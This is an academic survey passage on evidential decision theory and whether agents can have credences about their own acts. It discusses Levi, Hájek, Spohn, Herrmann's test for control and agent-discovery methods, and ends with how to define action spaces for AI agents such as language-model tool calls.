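Suppose somebody offers the walker bets that she will leave her umbrella at home, with payments in the same units as her other values. Taking the umbrella is worth 7.5 and leaving it 6. She can make sure that she wins by leaving it, so she will accept any bet with a net gain of more than 1.5, whatever the odds. She would pay 98 for a bet that pays 100, since leaving the umbrella would then be worth 8. But she wouldn't pay 0.1 for a bet that pays 1.1, since leaving it would then be worth only 7. By the usual test, she is both at least 98% sure and less than 10% sure that she will leave it.

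Rabinowicz and Hájek deny the first premise. When an agent bets on an act she controls, the offer of the bet changes how likely she is to perform it. Before anyone offered the walker 100, she may have thought she was very unlikely to leave the umbrella. Her answer to the offer shows what she expects to do now that the money is available, and doesn't reveal her earlier credence.

They also object that the argument would rule out credences about future acts, which its defenders usually allow. If you could win enough by wearing shorts outdoors next winter, you would accept a bet that you will wear them at terrible odds too. Spohn answers that when he says he is unlikely to wear shorts next winter, he means that he is unlikely to be in a situation where wearing them would be best. But Professor Procrastinate can't mean this when he says he is unlikely to write his chapter, because he thinks that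 writing it would be best and that he will put it off anyway.

Levi (2007), in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, uses bets to show that an agent with act probabilities would have to be certain of what she will do:

1. If an agent's credences determine the expected values she uses in choosing, they are equal to her fair betting rates.
2. If she prefers A to B, she should be willing to pay any price up to the full stake for a bet on A, because she can do A and collect.
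3. So her betting rate for A is 1, and she is certain that she will do A.

Rabinowicz objects to the second premise because someone who has any doubt that she will do A would be wary of paying the full stake. Levi replies that "accept the bet and do A" is a single option, and that an agent must be certain that she can carry out her options. Pollock calls this assumption action omnipotence. Joyce objects that Levi's argument may show what the agent believes when she has finished deliberating, but it doesn't show that she was certain of A before then, since her credence in A can change while she deliberates.

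Levi concedes that the argument depends on equating credences with betting rates. He says an agent could have some other sort of credence about her own acts without contradicting herself, but that it would be a "useless epiphenomenon" in deliberation. *Ramsey and Joyce on deliberation and prediction* argues that much of the dispute is about words. If credences are betting dispositions, agents can't have them about their present options, but it is easy to extend the model so that they can.

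### Would the rules of choice have anything to do?

In his most distinctive argument, Levi asks what would happen if an agent predicted her own choice. He calls an option admissible if the rules of rational choice permit it, and calls something a serious possibility for an agent if it is compatible with everything she is certain of.

1. The rules of rational choice should sometimes exclude one of an agent's options.
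2. An agent who gives probabilities to her options must be certain that she will choose an admissible one.
3. So it isn't a serious possibility for her that she will take an inferior option.
4. Something is available to her as an option only if it is a serious possibility that she will do it.
5. So all her options are admissible, and the rules exclude nothing.
6. To avoid this, she must not give probabilities to her options.

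For example, if the walker is certain that she will choose the best option, and taking the umbrella is best, then leaving it is no longer an option. That leaves only one option for the rule "choose the best option" to apply to. Levi thinks this would make the rules pointless, but he doesn't think it is a contradiction.

Hájek objects to several steps of the argument. He denies that a rational agent must be certain that she will choose rationally, since her evidence about her own rationality is seldom good enough for that. He adds that she could be certain that she will choose the best option without yet knowing which one it is. If Levi replies that an ideally rational agent immediately sees which option is best, then such an agent never deliberates, whether or not she has credences about her acts. Finally, Hájek denies that being certain of what you will do removes your other options. If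 you are certain that you will order the red wine, you can still order the white.

Hájek's point about rationality doesn't fully resolve the problem. Herrmann cites an argument by the philosopher Frederic Schick in which the agent must know what rule she follows, but the rule needn't be rational. If she also knows her own preferences and believes that her choice will be effective, she can work out what she will do. Jeffrey accepted something similar without mentioning bets. On page 85 of *The Logic of Decision*, he considers a dinner guest who prefers to bring red wine, and says that if the matter were totally within the guest's power, the probability of bringing red should be 1. In 1977 he added that an agent may still be unsure of her act because her preferences could change before she acts. So an agent can have intermediate credences about her acts while she still has something to find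 out or work out, but this doesn't explain how she could have them once she has finished.

Joyce's reply is meant to cover an agent who has already decided. He denies that an option must be a serious possibility in Levi's sense. If the walker is certain that someone has stolen her umbrella, then taking it is not an option. But if she is certain that she won't take it only because she has decided not to, she can still change her mind, and if she did, her evidence about what she will do would change too. Herrmann, whose own account of control is meant as a middle position, objects that this gives her the power to do something to which she assigns probability zero. Joyce's distinction still seems right about ability, since a hiker who has decided to turn left is still able to turn right. But it leaves open how EDT should value an act with probability zero.

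### Evidence about one's own choice

Huw Price argues that a deliberating agent has no evidence about how she will choose, so she shouldn't have a credence about it. Hájek replies that she usually has more evidence than anyone else. Other people may also know what she chose in the past, but only she can notice a slight inclination. If you are choosing between job offers from two universities and one raises its salary by $10,000, you would naturally think you have become more likely to go there, even if you haven't decided. You can also judge that you are more likely to order red wine than to order red wine followed by port, and that both are more likely than ordering a shot of petrol.

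In later work, Price suggests that agents may have credences about their options while they deliberate, but that these don't guide their decisions as other credences do. This is close to what Joyce says about justification. Katia Vavova thinks that Hájek's replies leave part of the puzzle unsolved. She takes an example from Berislav Marušić in which someone is wondering whether to run a marathon and has evidence that she may give up even if she decides to run. The runner can't simply ignore the evidence, but if she treats her perseverance as something to predict, she is no longer treating it as up to her.

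### When an act has probability zero

EDT has a further problem, whether or not Levi is right. Suppose the walker compares 7.5 with 6, decides to take the umbrella, and becomes certain she will. P(leave) is now zero, so V(leave) is undefined. She can no longer say that leaving the umbrella would be worse, although that was her reason for taking it. Savage's theory doesn't have this problem because it treats an act as a function from weather to outcomes, which keeps its expected value even if the agent is certain she won't choose it.

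One solution is to remove the act from her options. Skyrms says that someone who is absolutely sure she won't do an act should deliberate only about the others. This does no harm if she became certain by comparing the acts. But suppose the walker is certain from the start, for no good reason, that she will leave the umbrella. Taking it is then no longer an option, and leaving it is rational according to EDT because it is the best option that remains. Any choice would be rational for an agent who was certain enough that she would make it. To prevent this, we would need a separate rule against becoming certain of an act before considering the alternatives, and EDT doesn't contain one.

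Another solution is to require the agent to give at least a small probability to every act she is able to do. Many philosophers hold that anything possible should have a positive probability, and few people have good enough evidence about themselves to be certain what they will do. V(leave) is then always defined, but it may not measure the value of the option she is considering. Suppose the walker has a credence of only 0.0001 that she will leave the umbrella, and that nine times in ten she would leave it because she had to rush out to an emergency, which is worth −20.

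V(leave) = 0.1 × 6 + 0.9 × (−20) = −17.4

If the forecast improves and the chance of rain falls to 0.1, leaving the umbrella by choice would be worth 9 and taking it about 7.9, so she should leave it. But V(leave) rises only to −17.1, so EDT ranks taking the umbrella higher, because leaving it would be evidence of an emergency. As in the example of closing one's eyes, the description of the act covers things that the agent can't choose. The small probability has to be the probability of choosing the act, not just of the act happening.

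The remaining solution is to take conditional probability as basic, instead of defining it by a ratio. Hájek has long recommended this for other reasons, such as that the probability of a proposition given itself should be 1 even if the proposition has no probability of its own. Spohn favours a theory by Peter Fishburn that works this way, with a separate probability function over outcomes for each act. The walker's probability of getting wet is 0.05 if she takes the umbrella and 0.4 if she leaves it. The two options are worth 7.5 and 6 whether her credence in leaving the umbrella is 0.5 or zero, or she has no such credence.

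This makes it harder to derive an agent's credences from her preferences. Bolker's theorem provides one credence function and one desirability function, but Fishburn's theory needs a family of credence functions. Spohn compares deriving one probability function from preferences to pulling a rabbit out of a hat, and deriving a family of them to pulling out an elephant. Fishburn and a colleague derived the family only by adding probabilities from outside the agent's preferences. Spohn doesn't think this is a reason to reject the theory, because a concept can be meaningful even if we can't define it in terms of what we observe.

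Taking conditional probabilities as basic gives V(leave) a value even if the walker is certain that she will take the umbrella, but it may not be the value she needs. She may think that if she turns out to have left it, the most likely explanation is an emergency. So this solution works best with options that the agent can only bring about by choosing them, such as decisions or Schwarz's primitive options. It then preserves the comparison that justified her choice and doesn't require her to doubt what she will do.

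### What would be left of Jeffrey's theory?

Acts could still be propositions even if Spohn and Levi are right. Levi argues that Savage's states, acts and outcomes were all propositions, and that Savage only restricted which of them have probabilities and utilities in a given decision. The same proposition could be an act in one problem and a state in another. Spohn imagines Jeffrey's theory without probabilities for acts or for anything that depends on them. The result would differ only slightly from Fishburn's theory, and acts would still belong to the same set of propositions as claims about the weather.

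But Jeffrey wanted to treat all propositions alike, and his theory no longer could. Taking the umbrella would still be worth 7.5 and leaving it 6. The sure event would lose its desirability of 6.75, because that was an average weighted by the walker's credences about her own act. "It rains" and "it does not rain" would lose theirs for the same reason, as would "A or B" when A and B are both options. Sobel's argument that adding "A or B" to the list of options is harmless would then no longer apply.

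Jeffrey's treatment of choices over time would be weakened too. Tonight, the walker can have a credence about whether she will take the umbrella tomorrow. That credence would disappear when she began to deliberate in the morning and come back when she had decided. Hájek points out that neither change would be conditionalization, since she wouldn't have learned anything that justified the change.

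Levi also thinks his thesis rules out Newcomb problems. In the decision gene case, an agent who accepts that half of all people are carriers, and that carriers press with probability 0.8 and others with probability 0.2, must have a credence of 0.5 that she will press. So on Levi's view she isn't facing a proper decision. Jeffrey's last view is similar, though he reached it without giving up act probabilities.

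However, the agent could instead have learned that 80% of the people who press are carriers, and 20% of those who don't. She could use these figures as basic conditional credences, with no opinion about how likely she is to press. Pressing would then be worth −70 and not pressing −20, so according to EDT she still shouldn't press. She couldn't calculate CDT's values of −40 and −50, because they depend on an unconditional probability for the gene, and by Spohn's formula that would fix the probability of pressing. A causal theorist could still argue that pressing leaves the agent better off by 10 whether or not she has the gene.

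## How can one tell which propositions are under an agent's control?

If an agent has credences about the acts she is choosing between, those credences might show which acts are up to her. Herrmann bases a test on this idea. He objects that Jeffrey's theory takes the agent's options as given, and he wants to derive them from her beliefs and desires.

### Richness and austerity

Herrmann wants a model of an agent who sees herself as part of nature and still as making decisions. He requires the model to have richness and austerity. A rich model contains everything the agent reasons about, including herself, and treats her beliefs about herself like her other beliefs. An austere model leaves out anything she is certain is impossible. Both requirements depend on what she believes, so if she thinks magic might exist, her model can contain magic.

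Savage's theory fails on both counts, since it gives the agent no credences about her own acts and makes her rank acts she considers impossible. Jeffrey's theory satisfies austerity and comes close to richness, but it leaves out the agent's reasoning about which acts are available to her. This reasoning can matter a great deal, because discovering that she can do something may change her view of how the world works.

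Austerity also limits how one can fill the gap. The agent does only one thing in any possible world, and Herrmann doesn't want to add a special power to have done otherwise, so he looks for control in the agent's uncertainty about which world is actual. He compares this to the statistician Bruno de Finetti's treatment of chance. De Finetti didn't believe in objective chances, but he proved that someone whose credences have a certain symmetry will behave as if she believed in them.

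### Desirability tracking

We deliberate about things we take to be up to us. So if an agent controls which member of a partition comes true, and she learns something that makes one member more desirable, that member should become more probable. Herrmann calls this desirability tracking.

His example comes from Keats's unfinished poem *Hyperion*. Hyperion, the old god of the sun, is deciding whether to fight Apollo, who is about to replace him. Fighting is worthwhile if Apollo is alone, but not if his sister Artemis joins him. Hyperion can ask Phoebe, the goddess of prophecy, whether Artemis will join. Phoebe is never wrong, but she might ignore the question.

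Suppose fighting is worth 10 if Artemis stays away and −10 if she joins, and not fighting is worth 0. Hyperion's credence that Artemis will join is 0.3, and he thinks there is a 0.8 chance that Phoebe will answer, whatever the answer is. If Phoebe ignores him, fighting has an expected value of 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × (−10) = 4, so he will fight.

| | Artemis joins | Artemis stays away |
|---|---|---|
| Phoebe answers | 0.24 (he doesn't fight) | 0.56 (he fights) |
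| Phoebe ignores him | 0.06 (he fights) | 0.14 (he fights) |

An agent has full control over a partition only if, for each member, there is some evidence she might learn such that

1. given that the evidence is true, this member is more desirable than any other; and
2. given that she learns the evidence, she is certain of this member.

There must also be no evidence she might learn that would make a member the most desirable without making her certain of it.

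For "Hyperion doesn't fight", the evidence is that Artemis will join. Given that she joins, fighting is worth −10 and not fighting is worth 0, and if he learns that she will join, he is certain not to fight. The obvious evidence for "Hyperion fights" is that Artemis will stay away. But if she stays away, he fights whether or not Phoebe tells him so. "He doesn't fight and Artemis stays away" therefore has probability zero and no desirability to compare. Herrmann's solution is to allow trivial evidence, which Hyperion "learns" when Phoebe ignores him. His present credences give

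V(fight) = (0.70 × 10 + 0.06 × (−10)) / 0.76 = about 8.4

V(don't fight) = 0

and if Phoebe ignores him, he is certain to fight. So the partition passes the test, with fighting as what he does by default. If the battle were out of his hands, Phoebe's answer would tell him whether to hope for it, but it wouldn't change how likely he thought it was.

The test applies only while the agent has something left to learn, though learning can include finishing a calculation in her head. Herrmann agrees with Levi that an agent who has taken everything into account is certain of what she will do. He thinks we don't need a moment when she could still go either way, as long as we can explain deliberation.

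### Partial control

Now suppose that Hyperion can only try to fight or try to hold back. He expects to fight with probability 0.9 if Phoebe tells him that Artemis will stay away, 0.8 if Phoebe ignores him, and 0.2 if she tells him that Artemis will join. He never becomes certain of what he will do, so he fails the test for full control.

For partial control, Herrmann requires only that the best member be more probable if the agent learns the evidence than if the evidence is merely true. If Artemis joins, the probability that Hyperion doesn't fight is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68, because Phoebe might not tell him. If he learns that Artemis will join, it rises to 0.8. The probability that he fights is 0.88 if Artemis stays away and 0.9 if he learns that she will stay away. If Phoebe ignores him, the probability that he fights is 0.8, compared with about 0.71 before he asked. Hyperion therefore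 meets the condition for partial control.

The comparison with the evidence alone matters because the evidence might affect the outcome without the agent. Suppose Apollo usually called off the battle when his sister Artemis turned up. A battle would then be less likely if she joined, even if Hyperion had no say in it. Herrmann isolates the difference Hyperion makes by comparing Hyperion's learning that Artemis will join with her merely joining.

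When the partition has more than two members, Herrmann adds that learning the evidence must not make any rival more probable. Suppose three acts are worth 10, 8 and −100, and learning the evidence shifts their probabilities from 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1 to 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. The best act becomes more likely, but the expected value falls from −2.2 to −23.6, which wouldn't happen if the agent were using her control well. In the version meant to capture Jeffrey's notion of trying, Herrmann also requires that learning the evidence leave the desirability of each best member unchanged, so that the agent benefits only from the shift in probabilities.

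### Agents who have control but fail the test

According to Herrmann, if a partition fails the test for full control, the agent doesn't take herself to have full control over it. This seems too strong. Suppose Phoebe always answers. Hyperion will then fight exactly when Artemis stays away. Given either answer, one of his two acts has probability zero, so there is nothing to compare and he fails the test. When Herrmann applies the test to bets, he notes that the agent must be unsure whether she will learn the relevant fact. But it would be strange if Hyperion lost control over whether he fights because Phoebe was certain to answer.

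An agent can also fail when she is unsure what she will learn. Suppose the person at the shrub thinks there is a 0.8 chance that a botanist will tell her whether the berries are blueberries or poisonous. If she hears nothing, she will leave the shrub alone, because eating a berry is worth −33.5 on the earlier numbers. So she will eat one only if she knows it is a blueberry, in which case eating it is worth 5.

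V(eat a berry) = 5

V(leave the shrub alone) = 0

Given her present credences, eating is more desirable than not eating, so the test requires that she be certain to eat if she hears nothing. In fact she is certain not to eat in that case, so she fails the test, even though whether she eats is entirely up to her. She fails because "I eat a berry" is good news, since it indicates that a botanist has identified the shrub, much as "I raise my arm" was good news about the agent's health.

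Comparing the values of the two acts after she has heard nothing would not repair the test, because by then she is certain that she won't eat, and Jeffrey's formula leaves the value of eating undefined. Taking conditional probabilities as basic would restore the value of −33.5, but she would then be evaluating an act that her model excludes, which violates austerity.

Ties cause a different problem. If an agent is choosing between two identical tins of soup and expects to learn nothing that would favour either, neither tin is ever more desirable than the other, so the partition fails. Herrmann would say that the world settles which tin the agent takes, since her deliberation doesn't affect it, and suggests treating tied acts as a single option. This is harmless in EDT, because the disjunction of the tied acts has the same value as each of them. But it implies that the agent doesn't control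 which tin she takes, even though she could take either.

These cases suggest that the test requires more than control. Schwarz's modest sense of "can" allows for any suitable change in the agent's beliefs or desires, but Herrmann considers only the changes in belief that the agent thinks might happen.

### Controlling what someone wrote yesterday

An agent might also pass the test without having control. Herrmann grants this for the loosest version, which requires only that learning something be better for the agent than its merely being true, because she might enjoy knowing things. He leaves open whether passing the stricter versions is sufficient for control.

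A hiker will go left or right at a junction. The left path is worth 10 if it is clear and −10 if it is flooded, and the right path is worth 0. Her credence that the left path is flooded is 0.3, and she thinks there is a 0.8 chance that somebody will tell her whether it is. These are Hyperion's numbers, so "she goes left" and "she goes right" pass the test for full control.

Suppose a predictor wrote down yesterday which way the agent would go, and she is certain that he got it right. "He wrote 'left'" and "he wrote 'right'" then pass the same test as "she goes left" and "she goes right". In every world she considers possible, he wrote "left" if and only if she goes left, and austerity removes all the other worlds. "He wrote 'left'" and "she goes left" are therefore the same set of worlds, so no test that uses only her credences and values could distinguish them.

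The problem remains if the predictor is right only 99% of the time and his errors are independent of the flood. If she learns that the path is flooded, her credence that he wrote "right" is 0.99. Her credence conditional on the flood alone is about 0.79, because she might not hear about it and go left. Given a flood, "he wrote 'right'" is also much better news than "he wrote 'left'", with a value of about 0 compared with −9.6. If nobody tells her anything, her credence that he wrote "left" rises from about 0.75 to 0.99, and "left" is the better news on her present credences. So she passes the test for partial control over what he wrote yesterday.

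Few people would say she controls this. If she hears about the flood, she learns more about what the predictor wrote, but hearing about it has no effect on his note.

Other people's decisions can pass the test in the same way. Suppose a doctor is deciding whether to operate and wants only what is best for the patient. The patient will see the test results exactly when the doctor does. The numbers are the same as in the Hyperion example, so the operation is worth 10 if her heart is sound and −10 if it isn't. Without results, the doctor will operate. Whether the doctor operates then tracks the patient's desirabilities perfectly, even though the doctor makes the decision.

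### Two refinements

Herrmann considers two ways to strengthen the test. One comes from Frank Ramsey, who wrote in 1929 that "any possible present volition of ours is (for us) irrelevant to any past event". We could require the agent's credences about the partition to be independent of anything in the past. This would exclude the predictor's note, but also the hiker's own choice, which isn't independent of what the predictor wrote. Even without a predictor, she is more likely to go right if the path flooded last night. Any choice that responds to news about the past would fail, so Herrmann thinks the condition is far too restrictive.

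His other suggestion is to replace the conditional probabilities in the test with causal ones, which measure how likely something would be if the agent learned the evidence. If the hiker learned about the flood, she would go right. But the probability that the predictor wrote "right" would still be about 0.25, because nothing she learns today could change his note. The note therefore fails the test, but her own choice can still pass. The proposition in the patient example also fails, because her reading the results doesn't affect the doctor, who reads them separately.

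Herrmann expects that the best way to define these probabilities is imaging, which Joyce uses. To suppose something true by imaging, we move the probability of each world where it is false to the most similar worlds where it is true. Herrmann doesn't settle whether the desirabilities in the test should become causal as well.

The causal version deals with these cases much better, but it gives up the freedom from causal notions that Jeffrey valued. That loss may be smaller than it looks, since Skyrms had already pointed out that one needs causal judgment to decide which propositions are acts. EDT could use causal probabilities to identify the options and ordinary conditional probabilities to rank them.

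### Testing for decisions from outside

Herrmann's test uses only the agent's own beliefs and desires. In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) propose a test that an experimenter could apply. They define an agent as a system that would behave differently if its actions had different effects. A rock blocking a pipe isn't an agent, because it wouldn't adapt if the pipe were wider.

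In the main example, a mouse stands on the middle of three squares and sets off left or right across ice. It reaches the side it chose with probability 0.75 and otherwise slips to the other side. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left with probability 0.1. If the mouse sets off to the right, it gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7, compared with 0.3 if it sets off to the left. If the experimenter starts putting the cheese on the left nine times in ten, the mouse will set off to the left instead once it has learned this. It would also change direction if the ice got so slippery that the mouse ended up on the wrong side three times in four.

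The model has variables for the direction the mouse chooses, where it ends up, and whether it gets the cheese. Each variable also has a mechanism, which fixes how it depends on the others. For the direction, this is the mouse's decision rule, and for where it ends up, it is the slipperiness of the ice. A variable counts as a decision if its mechanism

1. responds to changes in how some goal comes about, even after the experimenter removes any further effects of that goal; and
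2. stops responding if the variable no longer has any effects.

The direction in which the mouse sets off passes the test, because the mouse adjusts it to where the cheese is and would have no reason to do so if it landed on a random square whichever way it went. The square it ends up on fails, because the ice is equally slippery wherever the cheese is. The test separates setting off from arriving, as we had to separate trying to ford a creek from fording it.

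However, the experimenter has to include both variables in the model. If she recorded only where the mouse ended up, its location would also respond to the cheese and so would count as a decision under the test. So the test can only be used to choose between candidates for an option that somebody has already supplied.

The predictor's note correctly fails this test. What the predictor writes depends on the hiker's habits, but it would even if he burned the note immediately, so he isn't writing it for its effects. If somebody pays him to be right, writing the note is a decision, but it is the predictor's decision, not the hiker's. The doctor is harder to separate from the patient. Kenton and colleagues assign decisions to the same agent if a shared goal connects them. If the model has a single variable for the patient's health, and both people's choices respond to it, the method would treat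 them as one agent.

Whether something counts as an agent also depends on what we include in the system. A thermostat wouldn't adapt if its heater started cooling the room, so by itself it isn't an agent. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known the heater would do this, so the thermostat together with the process that created it is an agent. Similarly, Kenton and colleagues say that in reinforcement learning, where a program learns from rewards, the training process adapts but the policy it produces generally doesn't.

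They prove that their method identifies decisions correctly under strong assumptions, including that agents always maximise expected utility and can find out about the experimenter's changes. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) objects that the method can find an agent in a model with mechanism variables but not in essentially the same model without them, that the agent's utilities have to be among the variables, and that the method gives only a yes or no answer. The paper proposes a continuous measure of goal-directedness instead.

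Another problem for decision theory is that an agent may not know what an experimenter would find. Jane's overconfident twin is certain that she will get across the creek if she decides to, so crossing can pass Herrmann's test for full control. An experimenter who varied the current would find that it also affects whether she gets across. That finding would help us predict where the twin will end up, but she can't take it into account when she chooses.

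### What an agent can ensure

Another approach is to start with a list of acts and work out what they give the agent power over. In *Cartesian Frames*, Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild (2021) represent a decision problem by a set of acts, a set of environment states, and a function that gives an outcome for each pair of act and state. In their example, a driver can take a seaside road or the highway, and then discovers a country road. The numbers show how much she likes each outcome.

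| | Rain | Cloud | Sun |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seaside road | 1 | 5 | 7 |
| Highway | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Country road | 6 | 6 | 6 |

*Informal Safety Guarantees for Simulated Optimizers Through Extrapolation from Partial Simulations* (2024) defines control in this framework. An agent can ensure a proposition if she has an act that makes it true in every state of the environment, and prevent it if she has an act that makes it false in every state. She controls it if she can do both. Before the driver discovers the country road, she can prevent an outcome worth at least 6 by taking the highway, but she can't ensure one, because the seaside road is that good only when it's sunny. After the discovery, she can also ensure one by taking the country road, so she controls whether she gets such an outcome.

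These definitions make Jeffrey's phrase "within the agent's power to make true" precise, but they assume we already know what her acts are. Garrabrant and colleagues treat it as basic that an agent can freely choose from a set of available actions.

The result also depends on which states we include in the environment. If the environment contains only the actual shrub, the person in front of the shrub can ensure that she eats a blueberry. If it also contains the states she can't rule out, she can't ensure this, because the berries are poisonous in some of them. That is the right answer for decision theory, but the same reasoning implies that she can't ensure that she eats anything if she can't rule out that her arm is paralysed. *Cartesian Frames* has no probabilities that would let us ignore such remote possibilities, and leaves adding them to future work. *Informal Safety Guarantees for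 Simulated Optimizers Through Extrapolation from Partial Simulations* also defines a weaker notion, manageability, which allows an agent to ensure something on the condition that other agents behave in certain ways.

Predictors make it harder to say what belongs in the environment. In Newcomb's puzzle, Garrabrant and colleagues treat the contents of the second box as a state of the environment. The agent can't ensure that the box contains the million, because in one state it is empty whatever she does. But the frame must give an outcome for every combination of act and state, including one where she takes only the second box and finds it empty. If she is certain that the predictor is right, she considers this outcome impossible, and austerity would exclude it. We could satisfy austerity by treating the contents of the box as part of the outcome of her act, but then she could ensure that it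 contained the million by taking only that box.

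## What should count as an action for an AI agent?

An artificial agent usually gets a list of what it can do from whoever builds it, whereas people have to find out what they can do. This list is the agent's action space, the set of alternatives its designers model it as choosing among. For a program that plays a video game, the list might contain one item for each button on the controller.

They also need a transition model, which gives the probability of each next state after each command:

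P(next state | current state, command)

Schwarz's robot, for example, had two commands in its action space, and its transition model gave a 0.8 chance of moving left after the command L. Many agents can't observe the whole state of the world, so a more general model replaces the state with the agent's history, everything it has done and observed so far. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) starts from this model. A policy gives the probability of each action after any history. The environment gives the probability of each percept, which is an observation together with a reward, after any history and action.

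### Commands and results

The transition model is useful only if the action space contains commands. Suppose a company uses an AI agent to handle refund requests. The agent can send a refund call to the payment system or pass the case to a person. The call has a 0.8 probability of succeeding, an outcome worth 10. Otherwise it locks the customer's account, an outcome worth −40. Passing the case to a person is worth 1.

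V(the refund is made) = 10

V(the refund call is sent) = 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (−40) = 0

V(the case goes to a person) = 1

If the agent's list of options contains "the refund is made", that option ranks highest. But the agent can only try to bring the refund about by sending the call. Sending it is worth 0, so the agent should have passed the case on. Hedden's hiker would make the same mistake by choosing to ford the creek. The mistake is easy to make in software because programmers tend to name a function after what it does when it works.

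Evaluating results also prevents the agent from using what it learns about the payment system. Sending the call is better than passing the case on if the call succeeds more than 82% of the time, so an agent that evaluates the command will change its choice if the success rate rises from 80% to 85%. "The refund is made" is worth 10 at any rate of success, so an agent that evaluates that result would keep sending the call even if nine in ten calls locked an account.

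Training data can introduce the same error. If a developer keeps only the records where the refund went through and trains the agent to imitate them, every example will show a call followed by a happy customer. The examples will leave out the locked accounts, just as V(the refund is made) does.

Even "the call is sent" describes a result if the network may be down or the payment system may reject a badly formatted request. The designer can then define the action as "the agent outputs a request for a refund" and use the transition model to represent everything that happens afterwards. Kenton and colleagues' test for decisions could support this choice if the model includes both the request and the refund.

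### Single actions and whole policies

Suppose the agent can also look up the account first, without reducing its payoff, to see whether the call would succeed. If it sends the call only when the call will work, and otherwise passes the case on, it can expect 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 1 = 8.2. But if it would send the call whatever it found, looking up the account is worth 0. The value of an action can therefore depend on the policy the agent will follow afterwards.

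EDT adds a further question about policies, because a policy can be evidence too. Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, introduced the distinction between treating only the next action as evidence and treating the whole policy as evidence. In their model, the environment has a hidden state that can influence both what the agent does and what it observes. Let h be the history, a the next action, e the percept that follows, u(e) its utility, and π the policy. Action-evidential decision theory uses

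V(h, a) = sum over e of P(e | h, a) × [u(e) + V(h, a, e)]

where V(h, a, e) is the value of continuing with π after e. Policy-evidential decision theory uses

V(h, a) = sum over e of P(e | h, a, and the agent follows π afterwards) × [u(e) + V(h, a, e)]

Both versions add up utilities over a fixed lifetime, and they agree if only one decision remains.

They can disagree when there are two. In an example from the paper, half of all people carry a parasite that will make them ill, which is worth −10, and that also makes them fond of cats. A doctor can remove the parasite before it does any harm, but a visit is worth −4. People who skip the doctor may meet a kitten, and petting it is worth 1. A hundred people who skip the doctor would divide up like this:

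| | Infected | Healthy |
|---|---|---|
| Fall ill without meeting a kitten | 40 | 0 |
| Meet a kitten and pet it | 8 | 10 |
| Meet a kitten and leave it alone | 2 | 40 |

Petting a kitten is bad news, so under both versions of EDT the agent should leave it alone. The remaining choice is between seeing the doctor, which is worth −4, and skipping the doctor and leaving any kitten alone.

According to the action-evidential version, skipping the doctor is not itself evidence about the parasite. The chance of falling ill without meeting a kitten is 0.4, and the chance of meeting one is 0.6. Of the 42 people who leave a kitten alone, 2 are infected.

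V(skip the doctor) = 0.4 × (−10) + 0.6 × (2/42) × (−10) = about −4.29

So the agent should see the doctor. The policy-evidential version gives about −3.55 for the same plan, so under that version the agent should skip the doctor. Everitt and colleagues explain that, before it has met any kitten, this agent treats the fact that it would leave one alone as evidence that it isn't infected.

Their calculation doesn't quite match this explanation. Every agent in their model takes two actions, so someone who has already fallen ill still has a second choice, although nothing depends on it. The calculation gives each alternative a probability of one half. So only 20 of the 40 people who fall ill early match the policy exactly, as do the 42 who leave a kitten alone. Of these 62 people, 22 are infected, which gives −10 × 22/62, or about −3.55.

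If we remove the idle choice, all 40 match the policy, because people who never meet a kitten never depart from it. Then 42 of the 82 people who match it are infected, and skipping the doctor is worth about −5.12. Both versions of EDT now recommend seeing the doctor. If we instead suppose that 80% of healthy people and 20% of infected people are disposed to leave kittens alone, whether or not they ever meet one, the probability of infection given that disposition is 0.2, and skipping the doctor is worth −2.

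Much of the disagreement is therefore about which proposition represents a policy. "The agent does nothing that conflicts with the policy" is true of people who never had the chance to follow it, just as "either I try A or I can't try A" is true of people who couldn't try. "The agent is disposed to follow the policy" describes the agent itself. Someone who wants to count policies as options has to choose between these two propositions, which can have very different values.

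Everitt and colleagues consider whether a policy-evidential agent could make rain less likely by planning to do something very improbable if it rains. They answer that it couldn't. Their theory allows only plans that the agent would carry out, and the agent wouldn't want to carry out most such plans when the time came. But this reply doesn't cover idle choices, which the agent loses nothing by making. Suppose people who have fallen ill choose one of the idle alternatives only one time in a hundred. By planning to choose it, the agent could raise the value of skipping the doctor to about −0.57.

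The requirement that the agent would carry out its plan rules out a plan in their version of Newcomb's puzzle, where the agent may look into the second box before choosing. With a predictor who is right 99% of the time, "look, then take only that box whatever it contains" has a policy-evidential value of $990,000. But after looking, the agent would gain $1,000 by taking both boxes, and taking only one would no longer be good news. So the agent can't count on following the plan, for much the same reason that Professor Procrastinate can't count on writing his chapter. Both versions of EDT tell the agent not to look.

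CDT has no such split. Everitt and colleagues prove that if the agent treats its actions as interventions, the next percept has the same probability whether the agent intervenes on its next action or on its whole policy, because an intervention gives no evidence about the hidden state. In the kitten example, CDT assigns a value of −4.4 to skipping the doctor and petting any kitten, so it recommends seeing the doctor.

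### Tokens, messages, tool calls and runs

The right action space for a language model is less obvious. A language model produces text one token at a time, where a token is a short piece of text such as a word or part of a word. When developers use a model as an agent, its text includes reasoning, messages to the user, and tool calls, which are requests that other software carries out. A run contains everything from the start of a task to its end, including the tools' outputs.

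*From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026) describes two ways of modelling such systems in reinforcement learning. If the model writes a single answer to a question, the action is the next token. If it works through several turns, with new observations between them, the action is its complete response in a turn. The paper arranges the possible units in a hierarchy of episodes, which contain turns, which contain segments, which contain tokens.

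Tokens come closest to being actions that can't fail. If the model selects the token "refund", that token appears next in the text, and the transition model adds nothing else until the message is finished. But a single token usually isn't specific enough to evaluate by itself. Suppose the refund agent begins its message with "The", and expects to go on to send the refund call (worth 0) nine times in ten and otherwise to pass the case on (worth 1). Beginning with "The" is then worth 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.1, although the agent could still write a message worth 1. Evaluating the token by itself is similar to the traveller's mistake of listing "take a train" as an option.

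A complete message leaves less undetermined, but it may contain several hundred words of reasoning that never reach anyone outside. A tool call is narrower, and two calls that differ only in spacing usually have the same effect, so a designer can treat them as one action. The tool call is the natural unit for the refund agent, whose value depends on whether it sends the call and hardly at all on how it words the request.

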